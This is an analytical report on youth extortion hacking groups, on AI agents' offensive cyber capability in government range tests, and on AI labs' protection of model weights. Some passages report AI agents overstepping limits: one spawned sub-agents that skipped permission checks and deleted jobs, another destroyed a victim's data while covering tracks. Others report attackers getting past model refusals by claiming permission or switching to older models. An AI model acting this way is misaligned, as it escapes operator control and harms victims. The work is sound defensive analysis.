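Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, continued hacking after his arrest. In September 2022 he was on bail for earlier attacks, and police had seized his laptop and were protecting him in a hotel. *The CSRB Lapsus$ Report and Arion Kurtaj's Methods Against Rockstar*, an anonymous account that cites the BBC, describes him breaking into Rockstar, a game company, with a hotel television, an Amazon Fire TV Stick and a smartphone. The account is a weak source for the equipment, but Lanterman (2023) reports that a court found he leaked clips of an unreleased game while violating his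 bail conditions.

Psychiatrists had judged Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he was guilty, which makes his case a poor test of deterrence. It is better evidence of the limits of bail conditions, because taking away a hacker's laptop does little when he can use a phone instead.

Jubair and Flowers pleaded guilty in June 2026, on the first day of their trial. Flowers was 18 by then, so he was 16 or 17 when they attacked Transport for London. They obtained the names and contact details of about seven million customers, and the attack cost the agency around £25 million, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *To briter dømt for ett av Storbritannias største datainnbrudd noensinne*, a Norwegian news article. The judge said boastful egotism was their main motive.

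Jubair also faces charges in the United States, where an indictment accuses him and other members of 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). Their victims allegedly paid at least $115 million. Jubair would have been 15 or 16 when the alleged intrusions began.

People in the United States lost more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency to Buchanan's campaign, according to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026). Spanish police arrested him at Palma airport in June 2024, and US prosecutors charged him and four others that November.

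Other cases are still open. *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the extradition of another accused teenager in July 2026. In October, the FBI confirmed several arrests in its ShinyHunters investigation (Ahmed, 2026, *FBI Confirms Multiple Arrests in ShinyHunters Investigation*).

### Did attacks fall after the arrests?

Lapsus$ continued after the first arrests but eventually stopped. City of London Police announced seven arrests on 24 March 2022. On 29 March the group posted that it was "back from vacation", along with a screenshot of stolen data and administrators' passwords. It then became quieter in public, but researchers linked it to more attacks that September. British police arrested a 17-year-old on 22 September, and Brazilian police arrested another suspect in October.

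The FBI saw no activity by Lapsus$ after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason. The Cyber Safety Review Board found the timing noteworthy but not conclusive, and added that a group often loses some time even by changing its name. By August 2023, nobody had reported a Lapsus$ hack for months, according to CNN (2023).

Similar attacks continued without Lapsus$. Scattered Spider's attacks on two casino companies made headlines the month after the Cyber Safety Review Board published its review of Lapsus$. The Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) counted attacks from that month as further support for its findings.

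Later arrests had similarly limited results. In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on Marks & Spencer, Harrods and the Co-op. Krebs on Security reported that by November, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters was again advertising for insiders and offering them a share of the ransom. *Alleged ShinyHunters leader arrested in the Netherlands* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Dutch police arrested an alleged leader of the group in September 2026, about a week before ShinyHunters said it had broken into the FBI. The attack may have been revenge for the arrest, or the group may have planned it long before.

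This record can't show how many attacks there would have been without the arrests. No count of extortion attacks is as good as the Cambridge count of booter attacks, because many victims tell nobody. Police also tend to make arrests after an unusually bad period, and attacks would probably have fallen somewhat after that anyway.

Arrests can reduce crime without deterring anyone, because people in prison find it much harder to hack. The 120 intrusions in Jubair's indictment averaged about three a month. If ten equally active people carried them out, and two went to prison and weren't replaced, there would be about seven fewer intrusions a year. But the Com has thousands of members, so replacements may be easy to find, at least for the less skilled jobs.

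Arrests also damage trust within a group. Brett Leatherman of the FBI told the remaining members of ShinyHunters that "Arrests have a way of changing who is willing to talk" and urged them to contact the FBI first. Since members often know each other only online, they can't easily tell who has started cooperating. This distrust may be the most useful effect of an arrest, and it doesn't depend on a long prison sentence.

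### Lighter penalties for juveniles

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that lighter penalties for juveniles may not adequately deter young hackers from offending again. It noted that courts often release juveniles quickly and that adult criminals recruit them partly because the law treats them more leniently.

The second point is stronger, because an adult who can pass the risk to a 15-year-old is less likely to be punished. But the Board's evidence that harsher penalties would deter the 15-year-old is weak and consists largely of opinions from security companies and researchers. Nagin's review suggests that a higher chance of getting caught would be a stronger deterrent. A criminal record or prison sentence could also make it harder for a young person to find legal work later.

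The Board's complaints about police resources fit the deterrence research better. In 2023 the FBI had about 22 staff posted abroad specifically to work on computer crime with foreign police. The US Justice Department had only one prosecutor focused on coordinating international operations against hackers. Adding people in these roles might raise hackers' chance of getting caught, without any need for longer sentences.

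### Steering young hackers elsewhere

Britain and the Netherlands also try to reach young people before they commit serious offences. The National Crime Agency's Cyber Choices programme teaches them about the law and legal ways to use their skills. A related British programme, CyberFirst, offers courses and scholarships. The Dutch programme Hack_Right works with young people who are at risk or have committed early offences, and directs them towards security work. In 2023 the Board found no comparable programme in the United States and asked Congress to consider funding some.

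The idea is plausible, since many young hackers enjoy solving technical problems and want respect for it. Most young people in the National Crime Agency's denial-of-service cases did not go on to more serious computer crimes. This makes the programmes hard to judge, because most participants would probably have stopped anyway.

No published trial seems to compare participants' later offending with that of similar young people who did not take part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in offending from 12% (the rate in the National Crime Agency's sample) to 6%, a trial would need about 350 young people in each group, so a programme that helps a few dozen people a year could be very effective without anyone being able to prove it.

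The arrest of a Dutch ShinyHunters suspect shows the risk of relying on success stories. A court convicted him of data theft and extortion in 2023 and sentenced him to four years in prison (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group*). He publicly renounced crime and later led a team at a security company that tests clients' defences by attacking them. His employer said he had vetted the man carefully (KSL, *Dutch 'reformed hacker' arrested in ShinyHunters investigation, police and boss say*). Investigators have so far found no sign that he acted against the company or its clients.

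If the new allegations are true, neither prison nor a good legal job stopped him. No court has ruled on them, and one case is weak evidence of how most former offenders behave. An AI lab could still reasonably hire a reformed hacker to test its systems without giving that person read access to the weights.

### What an AI lab can expect from the police

The police are unlikely to interrupt a theft. In the Marks & Spencer case, about twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the arrests, which is quick for this type of crime. A thief with a fast connection could copy a two-terabyte model in under five hours, so a lab would have to stop the transfer itself even if it called the FBI immediately.

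Arresting the thieves also doesn't recover the weights. When the FBI secretly entered the systems of the ransomware group Hive, it gave victims more than 1,000 keys to unlock their files and saved them an estimated $130 million in ransom. But police have no similar way to undo the theft of a model. They might seize the computers before the thieves publish the file, but they could rarely be sure of finding every copy.

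A lab has some advantages over other victims. Most known members of these groups live in countries whose police cooperate with the United States, unlike many hackers in Russia. A stolen frontier model would probably also get far more attention from investigators than stolen customer records. A thief is therefore more likely to get caught eventually, but a teenager who expects to become famous may not think that far ahead.

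The law probably deters employees more than outside hackers. The lab knows an insider's name and address, and an insider usually leaves records on its systems. In the OpenAI case, the FBI arrested an engineer nine days after staff found the recording device. A bribed employee also has more to lose than an anonymous caller, so a lab can make the next bribe more expensive by reporting insiders to the police and telling its staff that it does.

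Labs can help investigators by keeping detailed logs and getting to know investigators before an attack. The Board describes one victim that already had a relationship with its local FBI office. The FBI helped the victim contact a foreign police force, and the information the victim shared led to the arrest of one of the attackers.

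## Does AI make small groups more dangerous?

Lapsus$ had few members, worked in a hurry and was much better at deceiving people than at breaking into well-protected machines. An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a long task with little supervision. Agents can now supply some of the technical skill such groups lacked and do much of the slow work of searching a network. They help much less with finding a buyer for stolen weights or an insider who will take a bribe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which considers AI highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

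### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. It is small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately left a way through it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range.

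AISI then spent five months building a harder range with the security firm SpecterOps. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that nobody planted a way in and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models each started with a connection to the network but no login and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research division.

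The table shows the results on both ranges. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
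| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeded only 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of twelve successes in a row, so the true rate is probably above 80%. Both Astra models also went beyond known techniques by testing ideas about how the protected systems worked and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

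The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to alarms. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one Windows protection was off, and that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI compares this to starting with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore less informative about break-ins from outside, but extortion groups also usually start with a foothold, which they get by fooling or bribing someone.

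The lack of human defenders is a more serious limitation, although real security teams also miss a lot. Testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, took over networks at two infrastructure organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

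Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. In a separate test that used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none of those rated elite, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The Zero Energy task ended at control of the research systems, so it did not test copying a huge file past a limit on outgoing data.

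### What criminals have done with agents

Criminals don't need the best model to attack poorly defended companies. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), the security firm Gambit describes an operator who used three free, open-source programs against hundreds of online retailers. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Two of the campaign's victims lost the details of at least 600,000 valid credit cards.

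The agents looked for weaknesses, chose a route into each company and did nearly all the work of breaking in, often within hours. The operator started the attacks, suggested next steps in short messages that averaged only a few per target, and decided what to do with the access. The agents also made mistakes, and one destroyed a victim's data while deleting traces of the attack.

A scan cost about $25 on average, according to the operator's records. If the operator breached one target in four, as in those six days, scanning cost roughly $100 for each company breached. A similar campaign in November cost about $3 a target and took 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026).

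AI seems to help beginners more than experienced groups. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who breached at least 14 companies with Claude and GPT models. He gave vague instructions, and the agents identified weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He carelessly edited his CV on the same server he used to launch the attacks. Although the agents got him into the companies, TechRadar reported that researchers found no sign that he had sold the data or extorted anyone.

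By contrast, AI probably made a group of Russian-speaking hackers 30 to 50% faster, according to an estimate quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. At the top of that range, ten people could do the work of fifteen. The AI agent scanned networks and attempted break-ins, but many of its commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions.

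An AI agent can also read what it finds. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that one person who attacked Mexican government bodies used AI to examine more than 300 compromised servers and write nearly 2,600 reports on them. An intruder in an AI lab would face a similar task, because few people know where the weights are. Intruders today might therefore overlook less than those who searched hurriedly in 2022.

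Security firms know about most of these cases because the hackers left their records exposed, so careless hackers are probably overrepresented. The firms also sell protection against such attacks. But the NCSC's observations are consistent with the firms' findings. It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

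Police have also accused teenagers of using chatbots to hack. In February 2025, Japanese police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used other people's passwords to open mobile phone lines with Rakuten Mobile and resell them. The boys allegedly obtained the passwords themselves and used ChatGPT to improve the program that tried them. That December, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack on the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club that exposed data on about seven million customers. He had allegedly asked a chatbot for help with his attack program, but was reportedly already a skilled programmer. In both accounts, AI helped write code for a crime the teenagers had planned.

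### Imitated voices

AI can copy a person's voice from a short recording, so a caller can now sound like a particular colleague. In August 2023, an employee of the software company Retool entered login details on a fake page and then took a call from someone who appeared to work in IT. Retool said the caller used AI to imitate a real colleague's voice. The employee read out another login code, and the attackers then got into 27 customers' accounts.

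If Retool is right, the attackers used AI to imitate a voice and did the rest themselves. They had sent the fake link, and the caller knew the office layout and colleagues' names. Retool does not appear to have published a recording, so outsiders cannot tell how good the imitation was or whether the caller needed it.

Listeners are not very good at spotting AI voice clones. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people took a clone for the voice of the person it copied about 80% of the time, and recognised that a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time.

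A support worker at a large company has usually never heard the voice of the employee a caller claims to be, so the caller doesn't need to copy it, and any confident voice may work. AI may help attackers more by hiding an accent or an obviously young voice, or by making many calls at once, than by cloning voices. The security firm EclecticIQ reported in 2025 that ShinyHunters was using commercial AI voice services to automate some of its calls. If the report is right, companies can no longer count on a shortage of persuasive English speakers to limit the number of attempts.

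### What a small group can obtain

Neither Astra model is available to the public in the form AISI tested. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, and OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. A small group can use public models with safeguards, download open-weight models, or try to gain access to restricted ones.

Safeguards on public models have improved. The man in Ethiopia told his models that he had permission to test the companies, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten violations. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success. They aren't independent, because OpenAI also makes the model stricter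 for users it flags as high-risk. The operator who attacked the retailers had to use an older Claude model for part of the work because newer ones refused. This is fair evidence that safeguards hinder attackers, and a reason for companies to protect or withdraw their older models.

Nobody can cut off a user who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and the model's safeguards are easy to remove. The retail attacks relied mostly on Chinese open-weight models, the best of which are some months behind the leading closed models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so an open model as good as Sol would probably fail too. If open models take six months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, then by about May 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy.

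The software around a model can shorten that delay. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models against a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the other models caught up once a cheap program directed their work. A group may therefore get more from a free model than tests of the model alone suggest.

Restricted models are the hardest to obtain, but the forum members used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, without stealing any weights. A group that is good at bribing and deceiving contractors could try the same. It might lose access within days, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day.

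### Attacker classes when skill is cheap

RAND's scale ranks attackers largely by staff, time and budget. That is reasonable as long as difficult work requires more of all three, but AI weakens that connection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, within the $1,000 and several days that RAND allows a hobbyist. The $10,000 that RAND allows an OC2 attacker would pay for 59 such runs, if the attacker could get the model without its safeguards.

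AI helps with some attack routes much more than others, so it doesn't simply move every group up a class. RAND's experts thought OC3 attackers were much more likely than OC2 attackers to extend their access after getting into a network, and an AI agent could plausibly close that gap. The experts also rated OC2 attackers far lower on bribery, but an agent would help much less there.

A simple model shows what this does to a lab's overall risk. Suppose a thief has to get in, take over a machine that can read the weights, and copy them, with independent chances of success *e*, *a* and *c*. The chance of theft is

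*e* × *a* × *c*

If *e* is 0.7, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the chance is 3.5%. An agent that raises *a* to 0.9 nearly doubles the chance, to 6.3%. If the lab then halves *c* with a tighter limit on copying, the chance falls to about 3.2%, slightly below the original 3.5%.

A lab could therefore rate attackers separately for each route. It would assume that even a poorly funded group has OC3 skill at anything an AI agent can do over a network, and keep the lower rating for work that requires trusted people or physical access. Richer attackers will also benefit from AI, so the scale may still rank attackers correctly even when it underestimates what each class can do.

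### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and Linux kernel developers had fixed more than 1,000 in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The security firm Wiz has offered free AI scanning to operators of railways, hospitals and other infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*).

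These repairs protect only the companies that install them, and they don't stop an employee from believing a caller. They should still make an intruder's next steps harder. Zero Energy's software updates dated from before September 2026, so later repairs may have closed some of the routes the models used.

The evidence for better detection is thinner. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could help detect threats but does not measure whether it does. The NCSC says today's attacking agents are noisy and easy to notice, but warns that later ones may be quieter.

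Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little when an agent crashes a victim's server, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system may cost the company millions. Frontier labs are better placed than most companies because they can use their strongest models on their own networks before anyone else has them.

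### Defences that skill does not weaken

Defences such as security keys, two-person approval with physical devices, credentials that expire quickly and the deletion of spare copies of the weights work equally well against beginners and experts. Replacing lost keys in person also stops attackers who imitate someone's voice on the phone.

Limits on outgoing data have the same advantage, because a cleverer thief cannot make the connection faster. But they work only if the attacker cannot disable or bypass them. An AI agent can keep trying every route out of a lab, so a single unrestricted one, such as a backup system with its own connection, could make the limit ineffective.

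The limit on copying speed matters more as agents get faster. An intruder who needed 15.4 hours to take control and 4.4 hours to copy a 2-terabyte model at 1 gigabit a second would finish in about 20 hours, less than half the time Marks & Spencer took to notice its intruders. If copying were limited to 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than three weeks.

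## What have AI labs promised and built against such attackers?

The leading AI labs have published rules for protecting their model weights, and some labs specify which attackers they expect to stop. Anthropic's rules, which are unusually detailed, cover criminal groups such as ShinyHunters but not employees who can access the weights, the people such a group would most want to bribe.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

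Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. It used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 includes limits on what users can do with a model and a Security Standard that protects the weights. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 in May 2025.

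The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists and corporate spies, along with state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It clearly covers Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws.

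Anthropic wrote that last exception when few criminals could find such flaws. AI agents may now help much poorer groups find them, and those groups are still within the standard's scope. The promise has therefore become harder to keep, though its wording on criminals has hardly changed.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs, which makes it harder to trick an employee into installing remote-control software. Anthropic also sets decoys to expose intruders and requires partners that host its models to have equivalent protections. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

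These controls suit the threat well, because a caller who persuaded the help desk to reset an engineer's password would still need a physical key and a second employee's approval. But Anthropic said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and did not say how many there were.

### The employees ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has no access, even temporary, while a "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. The label "sophisticated" is a little misleading, because an engineer with the right job qualifies regardless of skill.

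| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover them? |
|---|---|
| A criminal group working from outside | Yes |
| A recruiter or support agent who cannot reach systems that process weights | Yes |
| An engineer who can request temporary access to those systems | No |
| An engineer with permanent access to them | No |
| An employee working for a state | No |
| A state that targets Anthropic specifically | No |

The policy covers criminal groups but excludes engineers who have access, and it does not discuss a group that bribes such an engineer. The exclusion presumably applies in that case, since the engineer would do the copying.

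Before version 2.2, the exclusion applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it in the same month that it began to apply the standard. The timing looks convenient, but the list of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives its reasons. Anthropic thought the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round a model's refusals, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk.

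This argument is reasonable for an employee who wants to misuse the model on their own, but much weaker for one who sells a copy to an extortion group. If the group publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can use the model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic was worried about. The company also cannot recall published weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it.

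These employees still need a second person's approval and are subject to limits on outgoing data. Because the standard excludes them, Anthropic does not promise that these measures will stop them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND counts insiders among the attackers SL3 should stop, so a lab could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But the policy no longer sets out fixed levels for future models, because Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid.

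The change matters most for protection against states. Version 2.2 required at least an ASL-4 standard, strong enough to stop state-level thieves, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. In version 3.4, Anthropic says such a model would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but makes this a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay its own work if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

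The same recommendation would cover insiders with the most access, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic therefore accepts that labs will eventually have to defend against the people ASL-3 excludes, but it has not committed to a date.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Under the new policy, the company promises to make a good argument and then judges the argument itself. The criticism applies less to theft by extortion groups, because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 commitment. But even that commitment is about effort, since Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, that it will keep its protections at least as rigorous as today's but cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness" against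 future attackers.

### The other labs' rules

The other four labs had also published safety frameworks by 2025. The labs revise these documents often, so the table, which compares the 2025 versions, may not match their current rules.

| Lab | Attackers | Protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No single class of attacker | Layered defences, restricted access and outside audits for models with "High" capability |
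| Google DeepMind | Those that RAND's levels are meant to stop | SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta | No particular attackers | Access for a small team only, with protection against hacking and copying |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | Security good enough to stop that attacker |

xAI's promise is the simplest and covers extortion groups directly, but it says little about how the company would keep it. Google DeepMind's is easier to compare with the threat. If these groups belong at the lower end of RAND's OC3, as their record suggests, SL2 would not be enough to stop them, particularly if they bribed an employee. Google has long experience of defending its systems and may well do better than the minimum in its framework.

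Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company free to decide that a measure costs too much.

All of these frameworks leave the main decisions to the company's own leaders. OpenAI uses outside auditors, but they may check that a control exists without testing whether a determined thief could get round it.

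### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. Regulators gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

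The code requires a company to name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The company should keep a list of every place it stores the weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and have independent reviewers check its security. It must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it. These duties don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

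The code does not exempt staff with privileged access, so Anthropic may owe European regulators more than it promises in its policy. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond the policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of protection. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, far less than a lab would lose if thieves published its best model. The law's main effect is probably to discourage labs from making promises they don't keep.

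SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it counts a theft of weights as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. If an extortion group stole a lab's best model, the lab could therefore pay for silence and would not have to file such a report unless someone was hurt or killed. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

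New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blog post on ai.rud.is, summarises the second one. Anthropic's report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, hourly identity checks for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted them and did not reveal which six they concern.

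The report again excludes governments that build new attacks from unknown flaws, as well as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers. It also expects the temptation to steal weights to grow, because labs are closing easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, such as distillation.

The most useful parts of the report describe failures. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. A thief who only copied files would not have left that clue, although other controls might have caught the transfer.

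In a different and much longer failure, about 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's suppliers used its models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The weights were not at risk, but the case shows that an important protection can be off for eleven months without the lab noticing.

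The report also describes the apparent unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, which began when contractors for suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key.

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort because it believed its exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets that allowed them to return to their usual work. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

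An account with standing access can reach a system at any time without a new approval, and so can a thief who takes over the account. Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to remove permanent, high-level access to the weights and give researchers tools that don't need it. Eighteen months later, some accounts still had standing access to sensitive systems, though perhaps only to customer data. Anthropic appears to be building what it planned, but more slowly than a reader of the 2024 plan might have assumed.

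Anthropic has also changed some of its longer-term projects. *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven candidates for ambitious security research, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even researchers never have direct access to the weights. These two would probably have helped most against extortion groups. Anthropic instead chose to prototype an isolated network and a way to verify which weights produced an answer, which are more useful against states. It may be working on the other candidates elsewhere.

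### What is known about OpenAI and the rest

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from people who complained about it. According to the Reuters account that AsiaOne published in November 2026, staff began warning about security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

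Their complaints were mostly about research secrets. Besides the shared code repository, OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the chat service Slack, where Lapsus$ searched for passwords at other companies. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work and that the repository does not contain the weights. The account is therefore good evidence that an intruder could once have learned a lot about OpenAI's methods, but weak evidence about how easily anyone could have copied a model.

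In August, OpenAI decided to move a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests that its leaders also saw a problem. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, runs the project. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job", but moving so many engineers at once could equally mean that the programme had fallen behind.

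The labs have also recruited people with counter-espionage experience. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that its board includes a former head of the National Security Agency. OpenAI uses "tented spaces" in its offices and keeps private meeting rooms separate from those used by visitors. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. Most of this is aimed at foreign spies. Office security would not stop a teenager who phones the help desk from another country, although better staff monitoring might catch an employee he bribes.

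Two specialists have estimated how secure the labs are on RAND's scale. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He named Lapsus$ as the kind of attacker that SL3 should stop. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 possible for American labs. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have begun parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind.

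If both estimates were right, a typical lab was not yet reliably protected against a group like Lapsus$ in mid-2025, and had made only modest progress in the 15 months between the two talks. But both were informal, and neither speaker named the labs they had in mind. The estimates also predate the work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so they probably understate how secure those two labs are now.

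### Can labs afford to be secure?

Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said AI leaders can't trade speed for security because of their priorities. He wrote that "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even against the United States' greatest adversaries. Strong security may still be possible if leaders are willing to move more slowly, or if someone finds a way to make security slow them down less.

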